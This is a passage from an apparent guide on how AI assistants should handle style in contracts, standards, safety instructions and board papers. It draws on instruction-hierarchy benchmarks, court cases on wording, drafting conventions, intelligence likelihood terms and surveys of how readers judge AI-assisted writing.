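IHEval (2025) added conversation history and the output of tools, such as search results, to the comparison. It also tested cases where instructions at different levels agree. Without these tests, a model could score well by ignoring everything that ranks below the system prompt, including a customer's harmless request for Spanish.

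Some newer models do much better. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations for the security firm HiddenLayer. On average, the configurations followed the system prompt in 84.6 percent of conflicts with the user. When the conflicting instruction came from a tool's output, they followed the user's request 69.6 percent of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 percent, so an operator still has to check the particular model.

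Several of these models were better at resisting unauthorised actions than at resisting instructions in tool output to change the language or facts of a response. A model that would never follow an instruction on a web page to send money might still follow one to change its wording.

In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026) tested 13 models in six languages. They divided each model's score when instructions conflicted by its score when they didn't, so a model that dropped from 80 to 40 would get 50 percent. Models averaged 45 percent on conflicts between operator and user, the hardest kind. Eight of the 13 are open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, which may be why this average is so much lower than McCauley and colleagues'. GPT-5 stayed above 95 percent in every language.

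The language of the system prompt mattered more for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 71 percent when the higher-ranking instruction was in English and at most 60 percent when it was in one of the other five languages. Twelve of the 13 models did better when the two instructions were in different languages, perhaps because the contrast makes the two sources easier to tell apart. The average gain across all 13 was 3 points. An operator serving French customers might therefore compare an English system prompt with a French one.

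### An explicit persona against an unstated convention

In nearly all these tests, two explicit instructions conflict, and the right response follows the one from the higher-ranking source throughout. Penny's case differs because the photographer never told Penny to keep puns out of the clause, and because the right response is playful in one part and plain in another.

A model could therefore score very well on these benchmarks and still write the contract badly. If it had learned that the system prompt always takes priority, it might put a pun in the payment clause. A low score isn't reassuring either, because a model that disregards the operator may also drop the playful voice from the reply.

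Two of the benchmarks come a little closer to measuring whether a model can tell where a persona should stop, but neither measures it. In some of McCauley and colleagues' tests, the user's request conflicts only implicitly with the operator's instruction. For example, the user asks for "a couple of examples" when the operator has banned the word "example". The operator's instruction should still take precedence. Moon and colleagues included personas, but they set each one against a second explicit persona and asked the model to introduce itself.

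Operators can spare the model this inference by saying in the system prompt where the voice applies: "Use this voice when you talk to the user. Write contracts, code and other documents in the usual style for their kind." That removes the conflict, and even the weakest model in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' test followed instructions that nothing else contradicted at least 94 percent of the time. However, each of those instructions covered a whole response, so the operator should still have the model draft a few contract clauses and check that the voice doesn't carry over into them.

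## Drafting contracts, standards and safety instructions

Contracts, technical standards and safety instructions give an assistant less stylistic freedom than almost any other text, because their readers expect a change in wording to signal a change in meaning. Even one changed word can cause a problem in a contract clause. Newspaper readers who see "the bank" become "the lender" assume that the writer was avoiding repetition, but a lawyer who sees "invoice" become "bill" in a contract asks what the difference is.

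Careful drafters repeat words on purpose, so a change of wording usually signals a change of meaning, and lawyers have good reason to ask why a word changed. An assistant that varies its wording out of habit misleads readers into looking for a difference that isn't there.

### How courts treat a changed word

Lawyers call this assumption the *presumption of consistent usage*. It is one of the *canons*, or rules for interpreting legal texts, in a list by the American judge Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner, which the journal *Judicature* printed in 2022. Under this canon, a word is presumed to keep its meaning throughout a text, and "a material variation in terms suggests a variation in meaning." Under the canon against surplusage (superfluous words), judges should give effect to every word if they can. If an AI assistant adds a synonym or an adverb that nobody requested, a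 court may therefore read the synonym as referring to something different, or the adverb as creating an extra duty.

In 1996, a US appeals court decided a contract dispute partly on a difference in wording. NL Industries had sold Taracorp a lead smelting plant and promised to *indemnify* it (cover its liabilities) for environmental hazards. Taracorp became liable for cleaning up another site, where it had sent used batteries to be broken before smelting. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Taracorp, Inc. v. NL Indus., Inc* (1996), the promise covered hazards "associated with" the plant, whereas for a different plant the same companies had agreed on hazards "at, on, or near" it.

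In *Taracorp v. NL Industries* (1996), the appeals court rejected the trial court's finding that the agreement unambiguously excluded Taracorp's claim. The appeals court thought it reasonable to infer that companies using such different language for parallel issues meant different things, and it held that NL had to cover the battery site.

If an assistant had polished that agreement before anyone signed it and changed both promises to "at, on, or near" for consistency, Taracorp would have lost its best argument. Making a contract's wording uniform can therefore do as much harm as varying it. An assistant that finds two phrases for what looks like one thing should point them out without changing them.

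The presumption has limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* describes canons about language as "rules of thumb", and Scalia and Garner limit their version of the presumption to a "material" variation. Judges may also use canons differently in contract cases, where Oxford Law Blogs' *The Textual Canons in Contract Cases* (2023) suggests that they prefer canons that are decent guides to what the parties probably intended. *The Ontario Court of Appeal Considers The Presumption of Consistent Expression*, by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, calls the presumption "rarely considered" and says that Canadian courts favour a practical approach over technical rules.

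A sensible judge might well decide that "bill" was only another word for "invoice". But by then both parties have paid for a lawsuit.

A drafter also can't avoid the problem by listing every synonym, as in "invoices, bills, statements and accounts". The law firm Weil warns in *Words Matter* that courts may look for a different meaning in each word, even when the drafter meant them to be redundant.

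### A missing comma and $5 million

Punctuation can matter as much as wording. In 2014 delivery drivers sued Oakhurst Dairy, a company in Maine, for more than $10 million in overtime, the Associated Press (2018) reported. Maine's overtime law didn't cover certain work with food, and its list of exempt activities ended with "packing for shipment or distribution of". There are two ways to read those words:

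- "Distribution" is an exempt activity of its own. The drivers distribute food, so they get no overtime.
- "Packing" is the exempt activity, whether it is for shipment or for distribution. The drivers don't pack, so they do get overtime.

The First Circuit's opinion in *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017) opens, "For want of a comma, we have this case." A comma after "shipment" would have pointed clearly to the dairy's reading. The trial court agreed with the dairy even without the comma, but the First Circuit reversed that ruling on appeal.

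Both sides appealed to how careful drafters write. The dairy said that "shipment" and "distribution" mean the same thing, so one of them would be redundant if both described what the packing was for. The drivers replied that the other exempt activities are named with "-ing" words, such as "canning" and "storing", and "distribution" isn't one. The court found the exemption ambiguous and adopted the drivers' reading, because Maine's wage laws exist to protect workers.

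The dairy settled for $5 million. Bloomberg Law's *Oakhurst Dairy's $5M Settlement Driven by Grammar Rules* (2018) reports 127 drivers, so an equal split would give each about $39,000 before legal fees.

The missing comma was weak evidence of the legislature's intent because Maine's drafting manual discouraged commas in that position, as Weaver (2017) noted in *First Circuit Cites Volume 126 Note on State Legislative Drafting*. The case concerned a statute, but a contract can contain a similar list. An assistant that adds the comma as a routine correction has chosen one side's reading. A clearer list would help, but the assistant must first find out which reading is right.

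### Five drafting steps

An assistant can avoid most of these problems by following five steps whenever it drafts or edits a clause.

1. *Define a term once.* If the contract says that "Invoice Date" means the date printed on the invoice, no other clause should explain it again. Two explanations can differ, and then the parties have to argue about which one counts.
2. *Repeat the term exactly,* including its capital letters. "Invoice Date" in one clause and "date of billing" in another may look like two dates.
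3. *Give each verb form one job.* If "shall" always marks a duty, a reader can find everything she has to do by looking for "shall". She can't if the drafter also uses it for predictions and statements of fact.
4. *Follow the precedent,* meaning the existing contract or the template it came from. New wording may get a new interpretation.
5. *Mark every change.* The other party's lawyer has usually read the previous draft and will concentrate on the marked changes, so an unmarked one may get through unread. Comparison software is a safer way to produce the marks than the assistant's own list of its edits, which can leave out a change it made by habit.

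The third step takes the most explaining. *A Manual of Style for Contract Drafting*, by the American drafting specialist Ken Adams, sorts contract sentences by what they do and gives each kind its own verb forms. The rules in this table come from his *MSCD5 Quick Reference for the Categories of Contract Language* (2023), and the examples are invented.

| What the sentence does | Verb form | Example |
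| --- | --- | --- |
| Puts a duty on the party that is its subject | shall | The Customer shall pay each invoice within 30 days after the invoice date. |
| Sets a requirement when the subject isn't a party | must | Each invoice must include the order number. |
| Gives a party a choice | may | The Supplier may send invoices by email. |
| Forbids a party to do something | shall not | The Customer shall not resell the goods. |
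| States a rule that applies once the contract takes effect | present tense | English law governs this agreement. |
| Does something by the act of signing | hereby + present tense | The Supplier hereby sells the van to the Customer. |

Adams wants drafters to decide what a sentence does before they choose its verb, and to test every "shall" by asking whether it means "has a duty to". "Shall" is therefore right in "The Customer shall pay", but "This agreement shall terminate on 31 December" should say "terminates", because an agreement can't have a duty.

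Adams devised these categories himself, and many good contracts follow other conventions. House style takes priority over his categories, so if the existing clauses use "must" for the customer's duties, a new clause should too.

Lawyers disagree about how much weight precedent deserves. Jeremy Telman, a law professor, told Scientific American that a court may already have tested odd-looking language, and that changing it is "rolling the dice" (*Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*). Eric Martínez, a lawyer and cognitive scientist, answers that bulletproof wording might never have reached a court. But people also sue over clear wording, and a clause is more predictable after a judge has interpreted it. An assistant usually doesn't know whether a court has interpreted the clause it is editing, so it has good reason to leave the operative words alone and suggest any improvement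 in its reply.

### The payment clause with two words changed

Suppose a contract requires the supplier to send an invoice with each delivery and a statement at the end of each month. Another clause lets the supplier end the contract if the customer pays late. The payment clause reads:

"The Customer shall pay each invoice within 30 days after the invoice date."

The user asks the assistant to make this "read a bit more smoothly", and the assistant writes:

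"The Customer shall promptly pay each bill within 30 days after the invoice date."

Each changed word gives one party a new argument, even though the revised sentence sounds fine and isn't ornate.

| Change | Customer's reading | Supplier's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "invoice" to "bill" | The contract says "invoice" everywhere else, so a "bill" is something different, such as the monthly statement. The 30-day limit doesn't apply to single invoices. | "Bill" is another word for "invoice". |
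| "promptly" added | "Promptly" only describes the 30-day limit, so payment on day 30 is on time. | Every word has an effect, so the customer has to pay as soon as it reasonably can, and never later than day 30. |

The customer's argument about "bill" is fairly weak, because the same sentence counts the days from the invoice date. The supplier's argument about "promptly" is better, because the word adds nothing on the customer's reading.

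Suppose an invoice is dated 1 March. The customer has the money by 8 March but pays on 31 March, which is day 30. The payment is clearly on time under the old clause, but under the new one a supplier that has found a better customer can say it was three weeks late and try to end the contract. The supplier might lose in court, but the threat could still win it a higher price.

The assistant should repair the clause by restoring "invoice" and deleting "promptly". If the user wants faster payment, the clause needs a number, such as "within 14 days". If she wants "bill" to cover something else, such as travel expenses, the contract needs a definition or a separate clause. Otherwise the original is best, and the assistant can say in its reply that the clause was already clear.

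A request for smoother reading falls far short of the near-certain welcome that a flourish in a contract needs.

### Fixed wording in standards, manuals and prescriptions

Other fields have dealt with the same problem by defining words in advance, as a good briefing defines "likely". Their rules differ because their readers make different mistakes.

| Text | Rule | Harm it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
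| Internet standards (RFC 2119 and RFC 8174) | MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons, after weighing the consequences. The words have these meanings only in capitals. | Two companies build programs that can't work together, because one treated a requirement as advice. |
| Maintenance manuals (ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English) | Each approved word has one meaning. "Follow" means "come after", so a manual says "obey the instructions". | A mechanic, perhaps reading in a second language, picks the wrong sense of a word and does the wrong thing. |
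| Prescriptions and drug charts (list of error-prone abbreviations from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, or ISMP) | Write "units", not "U". Write "5 mg", not "5.0 mg", and "0.5 mg", not ".5 mg". | A nurse reads "U" as a zero or misses a decimal point, and gives ten times the dose. |

Each of these rules forbids something an assistant might do to make a text look better. For example, it might lowercase the "MUST" in "The server MUST check the password" because the capitals look like shouting. That removes the word's defined meaning, and a programmer may treat the check as optional. Adding capitals for emphasis turns advice into a requirement.

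In a table of medicines, an assistant might change "5 ml" to "5.0 ml" to line up with "2.5 ml" in the row below. A babysitter who misses the decimal point will read 50 ml.

Varied wording is also dangerous in instructions that people follow while they work. Suppose a lift engineer's instructions say:

1. Set the main switch to OFF.
2. Put your lock on the main switch.
3. Open the control panel.

To avoid repeating "main switch", an assistant might change the second step to "Secure the isolator with your lock." If the wall has two switches, an engineer who doesn't know that "isolator" means the main switch could lock the wrong one. A colleague could then turn the power back on while the engineer's hands are inside the panel. The instructions should always use the term printed on the switch.

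If the user supplies the instructions as one long paragraph, the assistant can still number the steps, as it would for an evacuation procedure, as long as it keeps them in order.

Conventions from one field can be wrong in another. Under RFC 2119, "SHALL" and "MUST" mean the same thing, but Adams gives them different meanings in contracts. An assistant that applies his distinction to an internet standard will imply a difference that doesn't exist. The assistant therefore has to find out which convention a document follows, which many standards specify near the beginning.

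### Whether restraint means legalese

This caution doesn't have to lead to "hereinbefore" and sentences half a page long. The best evidence for that comes from experiments by Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson.

Their *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (2022) compared contracts with nine other kinds of English, in about 10 million words of text. Contracts had far more rare jargon, passives and odd capital letters. They also had far more *centre-embedding*, which means putting one clause in the middle of another. Here is an invented example:

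"The Customer shall, within 30 days after the invoice date, which means the date that appears on the invoice, pay each invoice."

A plainer version puts the definition in a sentence of its own:

"'Invoice date' means the date that appears on the invoice. The Customer shall pay each invoice within 30 days after the invoice date."

The plain version repeats "invoice" and keeps "shall" for the duty, so it follows the drafting steps as well as the original does. Its structure makes it easier to read, without any need for synonyms.

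*Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023) tested whether lawyers have the same trouble with legalese as everyone else. In the study, 105 US attorneys read contract excerpts in legalese and in simpler English, then took tests of how much they understood and remembered. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported the results alongside those from the 2022 study of non-lawyers.

| Readers | Recalled from legalese | Recalled from plain English |
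| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-lawyers | About 38% | 45% to 50% |
| Lawyers | About 45% | More than 50% |

Non-lawyers remembered at least as much of the plain version as lawyers did of the legalese. A second group of more than 100 lawyers rated the plain contracts better overall, more likely to get a client's signature, and equally enforceable.

Adams, who has campaigned against legalese for years, thinks the study was badly designed. In *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, he argues that its legalese was too extreme to be typical. One excerpt used "inter se", which he found in only 21 contracts filed with the US financial regulator over 60 days. He also considers the question about enforceability pointless, because two excerpts with the same meaning must be equally enforceable.

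His most useful objection for an assistant is that the excerpt he saw may not have included the phrases that cause the worst disputes, such as "indemnify and hold harmless". Lawyers disagree about what such phrases do, so simplifying them risks changing their meaning. The experiments support untangling sentences and moving definitions out of them, but offer little evidence for replacing a disputed phrase with an everyday one.

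Legalese may be a kind of flourish. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (2024), Martínez and colleagues asked 200 Americans recruited online to write either a law against a crime, such as arson, or a story about somebody committing it. In the laws, 48.1 percent of sentences had centre-embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another, compared with 5.8 percent in the stories.

Laws and stories differ in many ways, so the researchers ran a second experiment with a fairer comparison. They asked 80 people to write either a law or a tour guide's description of the same law for foreign visitors. The rates were 54.6 percent for the laws and 25.7 percent for the descriptions. Because the content was similar, much of the extra complexity seems to come from trying to sound official. The researchers compare this to magic spells, whose rhymes or strange words mark them as more than ordinary talk.

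The researchers also tested whether convoluted sentences come from editing, when writers add new conditions to an old draft. People who revised a first version used no more centre-embedding than people who wrote everything at once. But the participants wrote short criminal laws, and the result may not hold for a contract that lawyers have amended for twenty years.

If people with no legal training write this way when they want to sound official, an assistant that has learned from millions of contracts probably will too. A user who asks for "a proper legal clause" may then get "witnesseth", an old form of "witnesses" that sometimes introduces a contract's background. A legal-writing blog at the University of Texas (2022) quotes Garner, who calls the word a "traditional but worthless flourish". The blog's author found it 21 times in his collection of contracts and thinks that keeping or removing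 such words is probably harmless. An assistant should therefore leave "witnesseth" out of a new contract and delete it from an old one only if the user asks.

### What evaluations of AI drafting have measured

Published tests of AI contract drafting mostly measure whether a clause would work, which matters more than its style. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small, cheap models draft 22 kinds of clause, such as indemnities and limits on liability. The prompts targeted 34 ways a clause can fail and covered contracts with businesses, consumers and governments.

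Three language models graded each clause on nine qualities, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (likely to end in court), and people checked about 10 percent of the results. The final grade was the worst of the nine, so a clause with eight 1s and one 4 would get a 4, even though it averages about 1.3. This is a sensible way to grade a contract, since good grammar doesn't make up for an unenforceable promise.

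| Final grade | Share of 8,869 clauses |
| --- | --- |
| 1, ready to use | 23.9% |
| 2, generally safe | 16.8% |
| 3, ambiguous or risky | 36.3% |
| 4, problematic or perhaps unenforceable | 22.9% |
| 5, highly dangerous | Under 0.1% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano did best, with 42.6 percent of its clauses ready to use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did worst, with 9.3 percent, even though it was also one of the three graders. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better than any of these four. Consumer contracts had the most clauses at grade 4, which is worrying because consumers are the least likely to have a lawyer check their contracts.

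Two of the nine qualities concern style. "Formal Drafting Quality", which covers grammar, terminology and the conventions of contracts, was among the models' strengths. "Expressiveness", which here means clear and precise wording without avoidable ambiguity, was among their weaknesses. For example, Qwen 3.5 Flash wrote the clause "Disputes shall be resolved appropriately between the parties". The word "appropriately" has the same fault as "promptly" in the payment clause, because nobody can tell whether a party has met that standard.

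A 2025 study by LegalBenchmarks.ai compared 13 AI tools with human lawyers on 30 real drafting tasks. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that 73.3 percent of drafts from the best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were reliable, compared with 70 percent for the best lawyer and 56.7 percent for the lawyers overall. On 30 tasks, Gemini's lead over the best lawyer was a single task, 22 to 21.

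The National Law Review doubted a figure from the study's separate survey, which suggested that nearly all the lawyers used AI, but considered the drafting comparison valuable. It also noted that the leading tools scored slightly below the lawyers on usefulness. The study measured reliability, usefulness and how well a tool fits into a lawyer's work. It did not measure style, though a confusing draft would presumably have scored badly on usefulness.

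A test of *redlining*, which means marking proposed changes on a contract, is more relevant to the problem of unrequested changes. Legal Tech Monitor's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that lawyers scored 79.7 percent on redlining in an early 2025 comparison and beat the AI tools. Those tools are now old, so lawyers may no longer be ahead.

*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) tests whether models notice ten types of small change that introduce a legal flaw into a contract. That ability would be useful in an assistant that checks drafts, but a model that has it might still make harmful edits itself.

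None of these evaluations reports how often a model changes a defined term or adds a word like "promptly" when editing an existing contract. Narayanan and Singh's models wrote single clauses from a prompt, with no surrounding contract to match. An operator choosing a tool to edit contracts can't learn from these scores whether it would keep the word "invoice" unchanged.

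## Writing board papers and other briefings for decisions

Directors often vote on proposals that they know only from a board paper. Changing a word in the paper can change the vote, though it seldom leads to a lawsuit because the paper creates no duties. If an assistant drops a "might" or adds a flattering adjective, the directors probably won't find out, because they have no earlier draft to compare.

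### What directors need from a paper

Directors receive their papers before each meeting in a bundle called the board pack. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Board papers* (2020) describes papers that range from general information to a call for action and give more detail on complex issues.

Professional bodies broadly agree on what a paper seeking a decision needs. In *Effective board reporting*, guidance from the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, Pantelides (2026) asks for a summary of no more than one page that explains why the matter has come to the board now, answers three to five main questions, and tells directors what they have to do. The rest of the paper sets out the options, benefits, risks and costs. IoD Ireland's *Template for Board Paper Preparation* also has a space for the exact wording of the resolution. The Good Governance Institute's *Writing board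 papers* lists the lack of an accurate appraisal of both benefits and risks among common faults.

The Governance Institute of Australia recommends a formal style that is "factual, dispassionate and, where possible, evidence based", according to GGS's *Governance Institute of Australia Board Paper Guidance*. Pantelides wants writing that "spurs readers to action". A paper can meet these seemingly opposed aims if the author states the recommendation plainly and persuades only with reasons. For example, "We recommend the second supplier because it costs £40,000 less" is dispassionate, and directors can act on it.

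Pantelides draws on answers that 1,857 people in 1,676 organisations have given since 2018. The average board pack had 220 pages in 2025, 27 percent more than in 2019. Reading that much would take 7 to 20 hours, but directors reportedly spend about four, or roughly 65 seconds a page. Sixty-three percent of respondents weren't confident that directors had fully read and digested the pack.

Three-quarters said their papers were easy to read, but 54 percent said the key messages were buried and 47 percent said the papers were light on implications. So an assistant that makes the sentences smoother addresses a problem most of these boards don't report. The figures may overstate the problems, because many come from a self-assessment tool that probably attracts dissatisfied organisations, and Board Intelligence, which co-wrote the guidance, sells board-reporting software. Gearing-Bell, who heard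 the results at the institute's 2026 conference, reports that more packs were rated "poor" or "weak" than "good".

### Fixed words for likelihood

US intelligence agencies have stricter rules for their briefings than most boards do. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, sets out these rules in a directive, ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to use one of two sets of terms.

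| Probability | First set | Second set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the sets. Anyone who does must add a note explaining that the terms express the same probabilities.

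Suppose a board paper describes a strike at a supplier as "likely". The strike would cost the company £200,000, and the board could avoid that loss by paying £170,000 to switch supplier now. If "likely" means a 55 to 80 percent chance, the expected loss is £110,000 to £160,000, so switching costs more than it saves on average. If an assistant then replaces "likely" with the livelier "all but certain", directors will probably read that as 95 to 99 percent. The expected loss would then appear to be £190,000 to £198,000, and switching would seem worthwhile even though the strike is no more likely than before.

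Other lively phrases, such as "looming" or "poised to", have no probability band, so each director has to guess how likely the event is. Ordinary variation in wording can also mislead, because changing "likely" on page 1 to "highly probable" on page 4 makes the probability appear to have risen.

A fixed vocabulary works only if readers know it. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) points out that such word lists vary greatly between organisations and that researchers have tested only a few of them. A director who has never seen ODNI's table will use her own idea of "likely". The board paper's author can avoid this by printing the range beside the word, as in "likely (55–80%)". The assistant shouldn't add a range the author hasn't given, because choosing a number is a judgement about how likely the strike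 is.

### Confidence, evidence and judgement

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the basis is for an estimate of that likelihood. Anybody can say with high confidence that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. If, after one phone call, a sales manager gives a new customer a 50 percent chance of renewing, the manager should have low confidence in that estimate.

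ODNI doesn't let analysts put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An assistant could easily break this rule by joining two short sentences, turning "A strike is likely. We have low confidence in this, because it rests on one conversation" into "A strike is likely, though with low confidence". Some directors will think this means a strike isn't very likely, and they won't learn that the judgment rests on one conversation.

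The National Intelligence University notes that the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, the flawed analysis that preceded the 2003 war, used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress ordered evaluations of whether intelligence analysts properly express their uncertainty. Better wording wouldn't have corrected the evidence on Iraq, but explaining the confidence language might have shown readers how weak that evidence was.

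ODNI also wants analysts to put the main message first, separate information from assumptions and judgements, explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong, and assess other plausible explanations. Analysts shouldn't dodge hard judgements to avoid being wrong, so an assistant that adds "may" to every sentence isn't being careful by ODNI's standards.

Boards can't copy all of these rules, because ODNI bars analysts from shaping their work to advocate a policy, and managers write many board papers to propose one. The rules still suit the parts of a paper that describe evidence and forecasts. The recommendation can be as firm as management wants, provided directors can see where it begins.

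### Raising a problem and adding colour

An assistant editing a board paper can take *substantive initiative*, which means pointing out a problem with the content that nobody asked it to look for, such as a missing account of the risks or a figure with no source. Directors need this kind of help more than better sentences. One participant in Pantelides' discussions with governance professionals found AI "quite good at identifying the gaps".

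Such a point belongs in a note to the author. If the assistant writes a new risk into the paper, directors will assume that management has assessed it, when perhaps nobody has. A company secretary quoted by Pantelides said of papers that reach the board, "It still needs to be management's view." Deleting an unsupported figure is no better than adding a risk, because the author may have a good source for it.

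An assistant should rarely take as much stylistic initiative here. Persuasive words, such as "exciting" before "opportunity", push directors towards a vote. A confident summary can push them harder, because many directors will read little else. If the writer promises "savings of £300,000" on page 1 but discloses only on page 9 that they depend on a contract nobody has signed, the summary is wrong even though the body of the paper is accurate.

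Structure can also mislead readers. A "Key risks" heading above two bullets about how well the project is going suggests that somebody has analysed the risks. Pantelides recommends phrasing headings as questions, such as "What do we propose to do and why?", because an author can put almost anything under "Background". It is easier to notice that an answer is missing when the heading is a question.

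*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes the same problem in scientific papers and calls it "polished mediocrity". A rough draft used to give reviewers some idea of how much work lay behind it. AI can now give a hasty study clean figures and confident prose, so reviewers have to work harder to find out whether it has substance. This is even harder for a director with 65 seconds a page.

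### The payment terms, before and after

Suppose a company invoices £10,000 a day. Its finance manager writes this for the board:

"Standard terms: customers pay 30 days after the invoice date. We propose 14 days. This is likely to release £160,000 of cash."

She asks an assistant to tighten it up, and gets this back under the heading "Unlocking £160,000":

"Our generous 30-day terms tie up cash we need for growth. Moving to 14 days will release £160,000, with minimal impact on customers."

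It reads well, and it has changed the case in four ways.

| Change | Effect on the decision |
| --- | --- |
| "generous" added | Answers the question of whether 30 days is too long |
| "is likely to" becomes "will" | Raises 55–80 percent to a certainty |
| "minimal impact on customers" added | Makes a claim for which the manager gave no evidence |
| New heading | Advertises the benefit before directors reach the proposal |

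A better edit puts the decision first and leaves the forecast unchanged: "We ask the board to approve shortening standard payment terms from 30 to 14 days after the invoice date. This is likely to release £160,000 of cash."

The assistant can then be more useful by questioning the £160,000 in a note to the manager. That sum is 16 days of invoices, so it is right only if every customer pays 16 days sooner. But an appendix to the paper shows that customers take 41 days to pay on average, despite the 30-day terms. The assistant could ask why customers who miss the current deadline would meet a shorter one. It could also point out that the paper leaves out the risk of losing customers and the option of chasing late payers. Cutting the average from 41 days to 30 would release 11 days of invoices, or £110,000, without changing the terms.

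After checking with her sales team, the manager might send the board this:

"We ask the board to choose between two ways of collecting cash sooner. Customers now pay 41 days after the invoice date on average, against standard terms of 30 days.

| Option | Cash released if it works | Our estimate that it will | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut terms to 14 days | £160,000 | Unlikely (20–45%) | Some customers leave |
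| Enforce the 30-day terms | £110,000 | Likely (55–80%) | Staff spend more time on reminders |

We recommend enforcing the 30-day terms."

This version is longer than the original and includes a table nobody asked for, but directors need that kind of table to compare the options. The recommendation is also different, and directors reading the polished version might well have approved the weaker option.

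### The workslop survey

The researchers who coined the term *workslop* describe it as AI-generated work that "appears polished but lacks real substance" (from their *Harvard Business Review* article, quoted in Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025)). They surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. BetterUp, the coaching company that ran the survey with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, reports the main figures in *The hidden cost of workslop*.

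Forty percent of respondents had received workslop in the previous month, and 53 percent admitted sending it at least some of the time. Respondents estimated that it made up 15.4 percent of the work they received. About half thought less of the sender's creativity, capability and reliability, and 32 percent wouldn't want to work with that person again.

BetterUp also puts the loss at $186 a month for each affected employee. In an organisation of 10,000 people where 40 percent are affected, that comes to about $9 million a year ($186 × 12 × 4,000).

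Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, argues that the survey can't support such a figure because it has no comparison with work done without AI. People sent each other bad memos long before AI, and those who send workslop now might otherwise have sent something worse. The survey also counted the time poor AI work wasted but not the time good AI work saved. Without the savings, nobody can tell whether there is a net loss, even though BetterUp calls its estimate "a floor, not a ceiling".

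The survey question was broad. Collins quotes it as asking about work "you believe is AI-generated" that was unhelpful, low quality "and/or" seemed to show too little effort, so a sound report could count for that last reason alone. The examples included work that was "overly long, hard to read, fancy", so some respondents may have been complaining about style. The survey is decent evidence that many workers resent documents like these, but it doesn't reliably measure what the documents cost.

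### How readers judge the sender

Experiments show more clearly how people react to AI help, though most use short messages. *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, an earlier study of 887 working adults by Coman and Cardon, found that people rated AI-generated messages as professional whether or not they knew AI was involved.

The same researchers later asked 1,100 professionals about a congratulatory message from a manager, written with different amounts of AI help. According to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, the share who thought the manager sincere fell from 83 percent with little AI help to between 40 and 52 percent with a lot, and the share who found the message professional fell from 95 percent to between 69 and 73 percent. Participants were more lenient about their own use of AI, so writers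 may underestimate how strongly their readers will react.

Congratulations are a hard test because people value them partly for the trouble somebody took to write them. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) proposes that readers learn less about a sender's character from a message labelled as AI-assisted. If so, the label weakens the good impression a warm message makes, but it doesn't make a boast or an accusation look worse. USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications* adds that workers tolerate AI more in routine, factual messages and barely penalise light editing. The researchers highlighted the AI's contribution for participants, which real emails don't do.

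Experiments on workplace reports suggest that using AI can reduce trust in a board paper's author, although these results might imply little risk for such a mostly factual document. Samuel Meyers and colleagues asked supervisors whether they would trust an employee's report, telling them whether the employee had used AI but not letting them judge the work. The supervisors trusted the employee 68 percent of the time when the employee had not used AI and 24 percent when the employee had (Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*). They might have been less severe if they could have read the report.

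Tangermann writes that trust fell even where employers encouraged AI. In *מחקר*, on the Israeli science site Hayadan, בליזובסקי (2026) reports more precisely that trust fell where the employer merely permitted AI, but that the loss was smaller and no longer statistically significant where the employer explicitly encouraged it. This doesn't prove that the loss vanished, but it suggests that a clear policy helps.

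### Using AI for board papers

Guidance on AI for boards is recent. *Board minutes in the age of AI* (May 2025), a handout from two Australian institutes, the AICD and the Governance Institute, covers minutes rather than board papers. It describes using AI to draft minutes from notes, transcripts or board papers, and points boards to the risks and safeguards.

Pantelides' 2026 guidance on board papers reports that only 5 percent of the governance professionals and directors surveyed were confident that their organisation used AI smartly in board reporting. It recommends that a person review every AI output before it reaches the board, that authors disclose where they used AI, and that organisations check how each tool stores confidential data. It also advises organisations to check that a tool suits board work and to try it first on less sensitive documents, such as draft minutes. The executive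 who presents a paper remains accountable for it.

Letting AI draft the executive summary needs more caution than the other suggested uses. Pantelides sees a benefit in it, since a draft is easier to refine than a blank page. But the summary is the page directors are most likely to read, so any certainty the assistant adds there will have the most effect. The paper's author should at least check every number and likelihood word in the summary against the body. An operator can help by instructing the assistant to copy likelihood words exactly and to list any gaps separately.

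Human review works only if the reviewer is willing to overrule the AI. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, in which a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3 percent of other employees. The people who approve board papers may therefore be among the most likely to accept a confident summary.

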